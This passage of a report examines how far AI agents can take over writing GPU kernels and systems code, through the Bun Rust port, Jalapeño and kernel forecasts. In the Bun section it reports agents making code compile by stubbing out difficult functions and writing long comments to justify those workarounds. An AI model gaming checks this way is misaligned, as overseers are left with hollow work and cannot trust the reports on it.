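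Torvalds said in July that an automated reviewer does better than people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* (2026). In October he used Claude Code to change how Linux reads recently used file data from memory. Under his direction, it wrote the code and the test programs and reviewed the work. When eight threads read the same file, his laptop managed about three times as many reads per second. Other developers then found a race between threads that the AI's tests and review had missed, even with one of the world's most experienced programmers in charge. GPU kernels are prone to the same kind of error.

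### Bun: a million lines in eleven days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had a much easier time with review than Linux. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that requires programmers to free memory themselves. Many of Bun's bugs came from freeing memory too early, twice or never. Rust frees most memory automatically and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes, but Sumner estimated that a rewrite by hand would take three engineers about a year. In May 2026 he had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in eleven days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). This would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

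He ran about 50 agent workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. The main stages were:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote down the rules. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each translation, two other agents looked for bugs, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong.
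3. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, again with two reviewers for each set of changes.
4. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on all six platforms. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

Sumner watched the agents for most of the eleven days. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one point, agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments justifying such workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

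The old program made this possible because it already defined what the new one should do. If an agent was unsure how a function should behave, it could look at the Zig version. The tests are written in TypeScript and check Bun from the outside, so they work on both versions. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner also told the agents to keep Bun's architecture, so they didn't have to make design decisions that are hard to test.

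The result added about a million lines, too many for anyone to review in the usual way. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read them. Sumner read many parts next to the original and checked that the reviewing agents were finding real differences. This is close to the third degree of taking over, in which automatic checks approve the code, but Sumner made the final decision to merge it.

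After the merge, Bun's developers found and fixed 19 regressions, features that had worked in the Zig version but no longer did. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an `assert`, a check that the program is in the expected state. Zig runs the code inside the check in every build. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from release builds, so the released program no longer added the file, but developers testing a debug build would not have seen the bug.

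Another regression occurred because an agent had set a block size to a placeholder value of 64 instead of the original 2,048. This lowered the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but Bun's tests apparently did not. The compiler, the million checks and the two AI reviewers had missed both mistakes.

Nineteen regressions in a million lines is still very few, and Sumner lists 128 older bugs that the new version fixes. But that total includes only regressions found by July 2026, when the Rust version was still a preview. The preview had already been tested in practice on a large scale, though, because Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code.

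### Engineers still approve production GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is tiny compared with Bun, so an engineer can read all of it, but it usually has far fewer tests and may run on thousands of chips. *When AI Starts Writing Systems Code*, an invited talk at the 2026 machine-learning systems conference MLSys, states in its abstract that very few AI-generated kernels are reliable enough for production without significant human supervision. The abstract gives no count, but the speakers' group works on open benchmarks for such kernels and has seen the failures firsthand. The production cases at Google and Meta don't contradict this. Google's rule for tile sizes can't produce a wrong result, and experts checked the attention code that AlphaEvolve had changed.

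In November 2026 Together AI, which runs open models for customers, launched Together Compiler, in which agents rewrite kernels overnight and try hundreds of versions in one run. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that an engineer must still approve every change before it goes into production, however well it did in tests. The 3.7x is the company's own figure for its best gain in tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X, and nobody independent has published a check of it.

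This approval rule doesn't have to slow the search much, because the agents can discard hundreds of candidates without asking anyone. The engineer's work depends on how many kernels go into use. But Together AI hasn't published how its engineers review the code. Approval could mean a day of study or a glance at the test results, and engineers will feel more pressure to only glance if the company has to approve new kernels for every model and chip. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment doubled, while the number of reviews with comments stayed the same.

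### Which parts could machines take over?

Reviewers do several different jobs, and some are much easier to automate than others.

Someone first has to choose what to build. If the goal is only to make a service faster, a system such as AMD's Hyperloom can already pick which kernel to work on. But no test could have shown Sumner that Bun's memory bugs justified a rewrite. Linux maintainers are dropping some old hardware drivers that attract many security reports and have few users, and to do so they have to weigh those users' interests against everyone else's. An AI reviewer could give useful advice on such decisions. Proof doesn't help with them, because it can only show that a program meets a goal someone has already chosen.

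The choice of numerical tolerances looks more technical, and better tests could take over most of it. The right tolerance for a kernel depends on how its errors affect the whole model, so a program can run the model with the old and new kernels and compare its scores. It would need a lot of questions, however. If a model gets 94% of 1,300 questions right, the standard error of that score is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,300) = 0.0066

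or about 0.7 percentage points, so a real loss of half a point could easily go unnoticed. A proof could establish the largest possible rounding error in some kernels. But somebody still has to decide whether a 10% faster service is worth half a point of accuracy, and the answer may differ between a chatbot and a medical product.

Machines could help most with rare failures, because people are bad at finding them. If a kernel fails once in ten million runs, a million random test runs would miss the fault about 90% of the time. If that kernel then runs 1,000 times per second on each of 1,000 GPUs, it will fail every ten seconds on average. More tests help. Since the merge, Bun's developers have run its parsers (the parts that read code and data files) 100 billion times on generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. AI review can find faults that the tests never trigger. Proof is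 the best replacement for a reviewer here, but it works only for some GPU kernels. Reading a compiler's source code can't show that the compiler is trustworthy, even in principle. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a tampered compiler can insert hidden code into the programs it translates, including new versions of itself.

After a machine finds a rare failure, someone may still have to judge how much it matters. Torvalds and Ts'o disagreed about whether users were safer getting the fixes immediately or after more testing. AI could estimate the risks of both options, and maintainers might come to trust those estimates if they proved accurate. A test suite can't estimate these risks because it doesn't measure how much harm each failure would cause.

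The last job is taking responsibility for faults. An AI system can repair a bug, but it can't certify a patch under Linux's rules or compensate a customer after an outage. Better tests and proofs make that responsibility less risky to accept, but a person or company still has to accept it. Once the checks have a long enough track record, an engineer could sign for AI-written kernels quickly, without reading them, just as programmers already trust a compiler's output. But if the engineer has to understand the code before signing, as Torvalds expects, the amount of AI-written code in use can grow only as fast as people can read it.

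## Forecasts of when AI will take this work over

If Torvalds's view prevails and people must understand whatever they sign, AI will stay at the second degree of taking over, where people approve its code, no matter how good that code is. Few people who predict a takeover say who would approve the code, so whether they are right often depends on which degree they meant. Most also sell something that their forecast makes look more valuable.

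### Musk's forecast for the end of 2026

Elon Musk made the boldest dated forecast on 11 February 2026, at a staff meeting of his AI company xAI. He later made the meeting public on X, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). In *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), a machine-made transcript, Musk expects a point, "maybe even by the end of this year", where people no longer bother with coding and "the AI just creates the binary directly". He said this would be "a much more efficient binary than can be done by any compiler", and that source code "actually will not be needed probably by the end of this year". *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*, by engrlog, quotes a Reuters version that omits both the "maybe" and the "probably".

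Musk had business reasons to make the claim. Just before he spoke, a colleague had told engineers who write kernels or compilers to think about "whether it's still worth it", and invited them to join xAI's coding team. xAI also sells access to its models, which people would need far more if models produced every program directly. Musk's record on dates is poor too. engrlog lists his missed predictions of self-driving cars by 2018 and a million robotaxis by 2020.

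The forecast requires at least the third degree, because nobody can review a binary the way they review source code. It probably requires the fourth, because only AI could maintain a program that has no source.

As of December 2026, the forecast looks wrong, even with its hedges. The agents that wrote CCC, translated Bun and ported Claude's kernels to AMD's chips all produced source code, which ordinary compilers turned into binaries. The PTX experiment by Costa and colleagues probably came closest to what was forecast. It supports Musk's claim about efficiency for some kernels, but it started from source code and still needed NVIDIA's assembler.

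engrlog's main objection is cost. Claude Opus 4.6 charged $25 per million tokens of output in February, so a program that takes two million tokens would cost $50 every time someone rebuilt it. A compiler does the job for a fraction of a cent. engrlog also quotes Glauber Costa (not the Costa of *AI as a Compiler*), a software founder and Linux contributor. He argues that an AI better than today's compilers "would write a compiler and from that moment on, use that". The price of CCC supports him. At $50 per build, the $20,000 that its agents cost would pay for itself after 400 builds, if the compiler were good enough. The argument is weaker for heavily used kernels, where even a small gain in speed covers the model's fee.

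### What kernel engineers expect

Philippe Tillet created Triton and now works at OpenAI. AMD records that he appeared on stage at its event on 23 July 2026, and Downing quotes him as saying that "agents are taking over our jobs, in a sense, as kernel engineers". Tillet was describing something already under way and gave no date for its completion. OpenAI sells a coding agent and AMD wants customers to think its chips are easy to program, so both companies benefit from the statement. Still, Tillet was talking about his own profession, which he knows as well as anyone.

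Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, describes the change differently in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. AI wrote and tuned kernels for the company's Jalapeño chip, but he says, "We didn't replace our engineers; they just became super productive." He also says the team was shocked by how much Codex had improved between November 2025, when the design work started, and May 2026, when they began optimising kernels on the first chips. Tillet and Ho can both be right if engineers now direct and check the AI's work instead of writing the kernels themselves. Neither says how many engineers OpenAI will need for its next chip.

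In *Retire the Abstractions* (2026), Sul and Ré, kernel engineers at Stanford, expect the specialised languages and libraries that people use to write CUDA kernels to be retired "probably next year, or maybe sooner", which means by 2027. These include their own library, ThunderKittens, so the forecast goes against their interest, which makes it more credible than most.

They base it on two attempts at a megakernel, a single kernel that does the work of many and so avoids the gaps between them. In 2025 they first had to build a layer of simpler commands, because they could not keep all the details in their heads. Even with that layer, they spent a couple of months fixing race conditions and deadlocks. In 2026 they used agents to build a megakernel for a mixture-of-experts model without the layer. They described their ideas roughly and incompletely in the prompt, and the agents worked out the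 details.

Sul and Ré say that agents still need guidance. An optimised matrix multiplication is nearly automatic with the right prompt, but they have to tell the agent which PTX instructions to use and how to divide the work among groups of threads. No agent can yet write a megakernel from one request. They also kept their reference code, their error tolerances and their sense of what a good profile looks like, and they think a layer can be removed only if such a check remains. Teams that generate their own megakernels each have separate bugs, and they lose the shared testing that comes from all using ThunderKittens. Sul and Ré also knew the field well before they removed the layer, and a beginner might not notice when the agent fills a gap wrongly.

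### CUDA's advantage in two years

In a conversation summarized by 华尔街见闻 (*CUDA护城河正被AI打破，GPU的20倍溢价守不住了？*, undated), Dave Blundin, an AI entrepreneur, and Ramez Naam, formerly of Microsoft, said CUDA's advantage may weaken within the next two years as AI automates programming and AMD and other chip makers improve. They also said a GPU may sell for up to 20 times what it costs to make. Entrepreneurs who buy computing power would gain if that price fell.

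The forecast is too vague to test without a measure of "weaken". Profit margins might be the best one, because a price of 20 times the cost would mean a 95% margin, and customers who could easily switch chips would not pay that for long. But NVIDIA could keep high margins during a chip shortage even if CUDA no longer mattered. Customers might also leave because rival chips are cheaper, even if agents did nothing to help them switch. The forecast could come true at the second degree, since engineers can approve every kernel and still finish a port in weeks.

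Others think the change has begun. 凤凰网's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026) cites a Business Insider report in which Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a Korean maker of AI chips, says CUDA is no longer decisive for running models. Jeremy Nixon, the founder of Infinity, takes the software stack his company built for D-Matrix in ten hours as proof that agents are breaking NVIDIA's dominance. Both sell alternatives to NVIDIA. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has less of a stake in which chips win and makes the more modest claim that agents and DeepSeek's kernel language TileLang have made AI software easier to develop. Ankit Patel of NVIDIA replies that his company also uses agents to develop CUDA faster and test it more widely.

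### Do agents make compilers unnecessary?

Sul and Ré expect agents to replace languages for writing kernels. Some people go further and ask whether AI companies will still need the compilers underneath. Attempts to skip the compiler have had mixed technical results. Whether companies will still need one is a separate commercial question, because a compiler could remain useful even if agents wrote most of the fast code.

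The best argument against compilers is that they restrict what an agent can try. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026), a post by an engineer at Meta, describes how Together AI tested this while building its kernel-writing agents. Agents that worked directly on the source code of a large serving program produced faster code than those that used a compiler's intermediate representation, because the representation could not express some of the best optimisations. The company had expected the representation to help agents understand the program, and the agents without it spent about 20% of their time just reading the source.

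Other help from people also made the results worse. Giving the agents a collection of background knowledge reduced the speed-up by 25% to 31% for the same optimisation time. Agents given strategies written by experts did worse than agents simply asked to make the model run as fast as possible. This contrasts with *D2K-Bench*, where experts' hints helped every model, and with Meta's private chips, for which the agents had no other source of information. Hints may help only when they contain something the model doesn't already know.

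Agents have also beaten code that no compiler could match. maderix's *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?* cites an NVIDIA experiment from March 2026 in which agents spent seven days optimizing an attention kernel for the B200, trying over 500 approaches. Their kernel was 3.5% faster than cuDNN's and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. However, most operations don't run often enough to justify a week of searching.

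maderix nevertheless thinks compilers will become more necessary. A company might serve 5 kinds of model on 4 kinds of chip, with 3 number formats and 4 ranges of batch size. That makes 240 combinations, and agents would have to write and maintain kernels for each. maderix concludes that "at that point you've built a compiler, just a worse one." But writing the code would be cheap. With ten kernels per combination and $12 per kernel, about the most that Astra's matrix multiplications cost, all 2,400 would come to $28,800. Checking them would be the real problem, especially if an engineer had to approve each one and repeat the work after every change of driver.

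(Another of maderix's examples needs more caution. It has llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, replacing handwritten kernels with a code generator and going from 14.1 to 29.6 tokens per second on Apple's M3 Ultra. The model has 70 billion parameters of about 4 bits each, so every token requires reading at least 35 GB. The chip's memory delivers 819 GB per second, which allows about 23 tokens per second for one user, unless the program predicts several tokens at once. A reader also suspected that a language model had written part of the essay.)

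The developers of the compiler Apache TVM offer their new kernel compiler, TIRx, as a base for kernels written by both experts and agents. They deliberately leave many optimisations to whoever writes the kernel. In the passages that Barber quotes, they say agents should not have to reinvent basic tools for each project. They have written checkers for memory access and thread coordination, and have defined their intermediate representation in Lean so that proofs about it take little effort. They can imagine a future in which "we may no longer need a compiler that actually compiles anything", but in which agents still use its tools to understand and verify programs.

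NVIDIA has tried something similar. Its agents translated 24 operations from a Python-based kernel language to a Rust-based one, according to Diario TI's *La IA escribe kernels para GPU*. Both languages use the same compiler, so a program could compare not only the results of the old and new versions but also their intermediate representations, which was one of the agents' best checks. Across 347 configurations on a B200, the translations ran on average at 99.5% of the original speed.

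OpenAI is changing Triton to suit agents. According to Barber, Neil Dhar of OpenAI described at the 2026 Triton conference how the company uses Codex to remove hidden rules from the compiler. One rule merged a multiplication and a following addition into a single instruction, which rounds only once. If a machine that keeps three digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 in two steps, it rounds the product 5.6088 to 5.61 and gets 0.01, but with the merged instruction it gets 0.0088. A programmer or agent who changed a nearby line could stop the compiler from applying the rule and so change the result by accident. OpenAI removed the rule and wrote the merged instruction explicitly into its own kernels that needed it, but other companies had to find and fix theirs.

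Barber concludes that compilers are splitting into separate tools rather than disappearing, and declines to pick a winner because the agents keep changing. That seems right for now. The tools that check code are likely to last longest, since agents need them more as they write more code. The hand-tuned rules for making code fast are more at risk, because search can replace them wherever a kernel runs often enough to justify the computation.

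### Qualcomm's bet on a compiler company

On 24 June 2026 Qualcomm announced that it would buy Modular for $3.9 billion in shares, about 2.4 times Modular's valuation nine months earlier. Modular makes Mojo, a fast language that resembles Python, and software that runs AI models on chips from several makers. Chris Lattner, who reviewed CCC, co-founded Modular. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said the future belongs to "developer-friendly, horizontal platforms that can run across diverse compute environments". maderix also quotes an analyst, Yuri Goryunov, who calls the deal "a multi-year execution play" and warns that NVIDIA has a decade's head start.

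The purchase is a bet that customers will still want one software platform for many chips. A month earlier, *Three trends from MLSys 2026*, by Modular staff (Dunn-OConnor, Zhang and Liu, 2026), had argued that good abstractions help agents at least as much as people. Modular had an obvious interest in that claim, but GPT-5.6 Sol did write faster kernels for the B200 in Triton than in the lower-level PTX.

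The main threat to Qualcomm's bet on Modular is that agents may be able to rewrite a model's kernels for any chip in days, which would make portable compilers less valuable, along with CUDA. Even then, the purchase might be worthwhile, since Modular's engineers know how to build the checkers and representations that agents use. The price is weak evidence of how likely either outcome is, because Qualcomm needed better AI software quickly and paid in shares, which cost it less than cash would if the whole plan disappoints.

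### General forecasts, and how they apply to kernels

General AI forecasts rarely mention kernels, but some imply a date. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would often need new kernels to test its ideas. It would hardly count as automated if an engineer had to approve each one, so the target implies the third degree for at least OpenAI's own experiments. However, this is a company's goal, and OpenAI has an incentive to sound ambitious.

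AI Futures, a forecasting group, tries to predict when there will be an "automated coder" that could replace an AI company's programmers. One of its main inputs is the length of the tasks that AI can finish, measured by how long they take people. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would need 13 to 24 months to go from one-day tasks to tasks of two to eight weeks, which is the time Meta allows an expert for one kernel. KernelEvolve already does some of those tasks, which suggests that AI is further along with kernels than with other software.

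The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047, if it arrives before 2100. But the panel's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate all kernel work decades before it met that standard, so these dates are very weak evidence of when that will happen.

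The table gives the lowest degree at which each forecast could come true:

| Forecast | Due | Degree | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI creates binaries directly | End of 2026 | Third | Ordinary programs in wide use that never had source code |
| Tillet: agents are taking over kernel engineers' jobs | Under way | Second | Agents write most new kernels, and engineers direct and approve |
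| Sul and Ré: CUDA languages and libraries retire | 2027 or sooner | Second | Experts start most new kernels without them |
| Blundin and Naam: CUDA's advantage weakens | Within two years | Second | Large customers switch chips in weeks, or pay NVIDIA less of a premium |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Third | It runs new experiments without waiting for a kernel engineer |
| Forecasting Research Institute: general intelligence | 2047 to 2050 | Fourth | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs |

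### Earlier or later than other software?

AI could take over kernel writing early because automatic tests can check that a kernel works and measure how fast it runs. Most software is harder to score because its quality also depends on whether a new feature is useful and whether the next programmer will understand the code.

AI agents wrote prize-winning GPU kernels in a contest in May 2026. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, report a first, a second and a third place in different categories, out of 245 submissions. Claude Code and Codex wrote every line, and no person edited the kernel source. But the organisers chose the operations and defined what counted as correct, so the contest did not test whether AI can choose the work, which is part of the fourth degree.

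New chips could delay automation because AI models have few examples to learn from. maderix cites *KernelCraft*, a March 2026 benchmark using unfamiliar instruction sets. GPT-5.2 solved 56% of the basic operations and almost none of the larger blocks. On one task, agents' code ran 2.5 times as fast as the compiler's, while human experts' code ran 20 times as fast. Good documentation roughly tripled the success rate. GPT-5.2 is now an old model, but each new instruction set brings the same difficulty, and chip makers need software most urgently when the fewest examples exist.

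Hidden numerical errors could also delay AI's takeover of kernel writing. Users often notice when ordinary software fails, but a faulty kernel may only make a model slightly worse, as AMD's did at 64 simultaneous requests. Testing whole models takes far more resources than timing one kernel. The MLSys speakers still saw very few AI-written kernels that were ready for production without much supervision.

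Kernels will therefore probably reach the second degree before most other software, and at some companies they seem to have already. The third degree should come first for common operations on well-documented chips, where engineers can reuse the same checks thousands of times. People may have to keep approving the first kernels for a new chip longer than they approve code for an ordinary web application, even if agents write all of the kernels.

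## Chip design, manufacture and the software that follows

Every new chip needs new kernels, and chip design is also mostly computer work. AI could therefore save time before and after a chip is made. Better software helps much less with the stages in between, which depend on factories and data centres.

### From first idea to full use

The table gives rough durations for one generation of an AI chip, before AI did much of the work.

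| Stage | What happens | Months | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the arithmetic units, memory and instructions | 8 | Software |
| Logic design | They describe the circuits in code, for example in Verilog | 6 | Software |
| Verification | They check that the circuits follow the specification | 8 | Software |
| Physical layout | They place the circuits and wires on the silicon | 6 | Software |
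| Fabrication | A factory builds the first chips layer by layer | 4 | Physical |
| Packaging | A plant joins each chip to its memory | 2 | Physical |
| First tests | Engineers run the chips and look for faults | 3 | Both |
| Corrected version | The factory makes and packages a revised chip | 6 | Physical |
| Wide use | Factories produce in volume and data centres install the chips | 9 | Physical |
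| Kernels | Programmers tune the code until it uses the chip well | 18 | Software |

The split between stages is illustrative, and some of them overlap, but the totals are realistic. The table allows 28 months from concept to tape-out, when the designers send the finished layout to the factory. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives the usual time as two to three years. The physical stages follow the schedule of Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip for running language models. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates its tape-out to November 2025. The first chips came online in May 2026, and OpenAI expects most of the production at the end of 2027. The 18 months for kernels are based on the history of FlashAttention, the standard attention kernel.

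### How far FlashAttention lagged behind the chips

On NVIDIA's H100, the second version of FlashAttention reached only 35% of the chip's peak speed, while good matrix multiplication kernels reached 80% to 90%. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the older kernel did not use the H100's new instructions and ran too many operations one after another.

On the H100, the exponentials in attention take about half as long as the matrix multiplications. A kernel that alternates between the two leaves the tensor cores idle for a third of the time. FlashAttention-3 splits its threads into two groups, so one group can use the tensor cores while the other computes exponentials. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 trillion operations per second to between 620 and 640 trillion. With several other changes, FlashAttention-3 reached up to 75% utilisation and ran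 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass.

FlashAttention-3 was released in July 2024, 22 months after NVIDIA announced that the H100 was in full production. If attention takes a fifth of a program's running time, making attention 1.75 times as fast cuts the total by 8.6%. FlashAttention users went without that saving for those 22 months. Users of NVIDIA's cuDNN library waited less, because cuDNN had attention code for the H100 before FlashAttention-3 came out, though FlashAttention-3 was faster on long inputs with 16-bit numbers.

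The next round was faster. Zadouri and colleagues published FlashAttention-4 in March 2026, about 15 months after NVIDIA started shipping Blackwell chips in quantity, having presented an early version in August 2025. In autumn 2026, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah) reported an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 across 24 tests on the B200, although the new version's forward pass for causal attention was 1.5% slower. By then NVIDIA was already shipping Rubin, Blackwell's successor.

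Agents may have closed part of this gap sooner. The NVIDIA agents that maderix described had already produced kernels up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 the month the paper appeared. The 10.5% is a best case and the 7.3% is an average, but the gains are similar in size, and the agents reached theirs about six months earlier.

### Kernels for unfamiliar chips

NVIDIA's agents could draw on years of public CUDA code. A chip with a new instruction set may have no code to learn from, and often has no good compiler either. In *KernelCraft*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can write assembly code for such chips from the documentation. They used three accelerators: PLENA, a research design they ran in a simulator; an AMD neural processor; and Google's Coral, which builds on the open RISC-V instruction set.

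The benchmark has 23 AI tasks, each in five sizes, though no chip supports all of them. An agent receives the task and a description of the chip's instructions and memory. It writes a kernel, runs it, and compares the contents of memory with the expected result. It can also search the documentation. It has 15 rounds for a single operation, 20 for a combined operation such as attention, and 25 for a complete block of a model. The success rates were:

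| Model and tasks | PLENA | AMD | Coral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single operations | 74% | 27% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, combined operations | 48% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2, complete blocks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, all tasks | 56% | 17% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all tasks | 35% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, all tasks | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| DeepSeek R1, all tasks | 1% | 1% | 1% |

(maderix gives 56% as GPT-5.2's rate on basic operations, as does the introduction of *KernelCraft* itself, but the detailed results show that it covers all the PLENA tasks.)

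The documentation for PLENA was nearly three times as long as that for AMD's chip, and GPT-5.2 succeeded about three times as often on PLENA. The chips differ in other ways, but further tests suggest that documentation matters. When Nie and colleagues added one finished attention kernel for PLENA to the prompt, GPT-5.2's success rate on a related kind of attention rose from one in five to four in five. On an ordinary RISC-V processor, removing the description of the instruction set made no difference, presumably because the model already knew it.

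The kernels that worked were often about as fast as the compiler's. On AMD's chip, the best agent's kernels ran at 0.83 to 1.18 times the compiler's speed. On PLENA they were faster for normalisation, but simple element-wise operations fell to about 0.64 times at larger sizes. The biggest gains were on Coral, where one block of an image model ran 7.9 times as fast. This block contains batch normalisation, which adjusts each number x with four constants:

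γ(x − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)x + (β − γμ/σ)

The right-hand side needs only two constants, γ/σ and β − γμ/σ, which a program can calculate in advance. The compiler's version kept converting between integers and floating-point numbers inside its innermost loop. The agent avoided these conversions by storing the two constants in a form that works with integers. The technique is well known, but Coral's compiler didn't have it yet.

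People who knew the chip wrote far faster kernels than the agent did. For one kind of convolution on Coral, the development team's handwritten kernels ran 18 to 32 times as fast as the compiler's at three sizes. The agent's ran 2.5 times as fast as the compiler's at the smallest size and about half as fast at the other two. Current models would probably do better, but to match these experts, their kernels would have to run many times as fast as the agent's.

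### Trying out a chip before making it

If agents can write good kernels from documentation, engineers can use these agents while the chip exists only in simulation. Today a design team often has to judge a proposed instruction set by rough calculations or a few handwritten kernels, because writing more would take months and the design may change the next week. Agents could write kernels for each proposal, run real models in the simulator and rewrite the kernels whenever the design changes.

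The quality of those kernels affects which design looks best. Take attention on Blackwell, where a typical tile needs 1,024 cycles for matrix multiplication and 1,024 for exponentials. Suppose the designers have room for either 25% faster matrix units or twice as many exponential units. Ignoring other limits, the tile would take this many cycles:

| Kernel used in the test | Original chip | Faster matrix units | More exponential units |
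|---|---|---|---|
| Does one step after the other | 2,048 | 1,843 | 1,536 |
| Does both at once | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Does both at once, with half the exponentials on other units | 1,024 | 819 | 1,024 |

The extra exponential units look like the better choice with the simple kernel, but with the best kernel they add nothing, and the faster matrix units give the full 25%. The real choice is less clear, because real kernels never overlap the steps perfectly and the other units are also used for other work. NVIDIA doubled the exponential units in the B300, a later Blackwell chip. But a team that tests its designs with poor kernels could easily use chip area for the wrong units.

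Agents may also suggest changes to the chip. Nie and colleagues noticed that agents proposed new instructions when the existing ones were inefficient. They then tested this with diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once instead of writing them in order. PLENA lacked suitable instructions for these models, and the team withheld from the agent a set that experts had designed. In a conversation with a person, the agent found the gap and proposed instructions close to the experts'. This is one case with human help, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would find such gaps on their own.

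Simulation has limits too. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's simulator for Jalapeño predicts the real chip's speed to within 5%. That is accurate enough to choose between the designs in the table, but perhaps not between two designs that differ by 2%.

### What AI did on Jalapeño

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that this used to take 18 months to two years. The nine months leave out some earlier work. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which is the better figure to compare with HotHardware's two to three years. (Ho also refers to the work as starting in November 2025. That can't be when the design began, because a nine-month design would then have ended after the first chips were already running.)

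It is hard to tell how much time AI saved. OpenAI had an experienced team and plenty of money, and OpenAI (2026) credits both its own models and Broadcom's expertise in turning the design into silicon. The team also avoided difficult technologies such as stacking chips. Ho won't promise that the next chip will take nine months, only that it will take less time than it would without AI.

The effect on the circuits is clearer. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that changes proposed by its models had reduced the circuit area of Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13% and of its matrix unit by 10%. (Shan and colleagues had given 8% for the vector unit in August.) One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI measured that saving after synthesis, the step that turns code into logic gates, so it isn't one the synthesis tools would have found anyway,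 as they would have with AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit. The finished chips work with these changes, but the percentages apply to two units, not the whole chip.

OpenAI has since worked on AMD's chips and claims improvements of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area, though it doesn't explain how it combined the three. It calls this a year's progress in less than five months. AMD had already optimised these circuits heavily, and it included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture.

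AI may have helped most after the chips arrived. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that Codex helped the team get three open models running fast within two months, although none was in the original plan. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. On the three models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. They point out that Rubin is a fairer comparison because it uses the same newer type of memory as Jalapeño. Against early Rubin results, Jalapeño still led on output per watt but was about equal on output per dollar.

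Jalapeño went from first chips to competitive speed in three months, much less than the 22 months FlashAttention took on the H100. The comparison somewhat favors Jalapeño, because OpenAI tested it only on one-off requests, which Shan and colleagues consider much easier to tune for than long conversations. But it suggests that the table's 18 months for kernels is already out of date for a company with strong agents and its own chip.

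OpenAI also designed the chip with AI programmers in mind. Each core has a cache that loads data automatically, whereas on most AI chips the programmer controls every transfer. This avoids some delays, but the program has to request data well in advance. Shan and colleagues consider the timing hard for people to reason about, and think OpenAI accepted that difficulty because Codex can search for the best timing. If they are right, AI-written kernels have already changed what hardware is worth building.

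### Layout, verification and the AlphaChip dispute

Google made the best-known claim about using AI for physical layout. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a system trained by reinforcement learning could position a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, in under six hours. They said the results were at least as good as those of human experts, who needed months. Google later named the system AlphaChip and reports using it for several generations of its TPU chips.

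In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and tested it on public designs. An older search method and a commercial tool generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the test was unfair, because the San Diego team had not first trained the system on other chips, had used much less computing power and had stopped the training too early. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper, let it stand and published an addendum in 2024.

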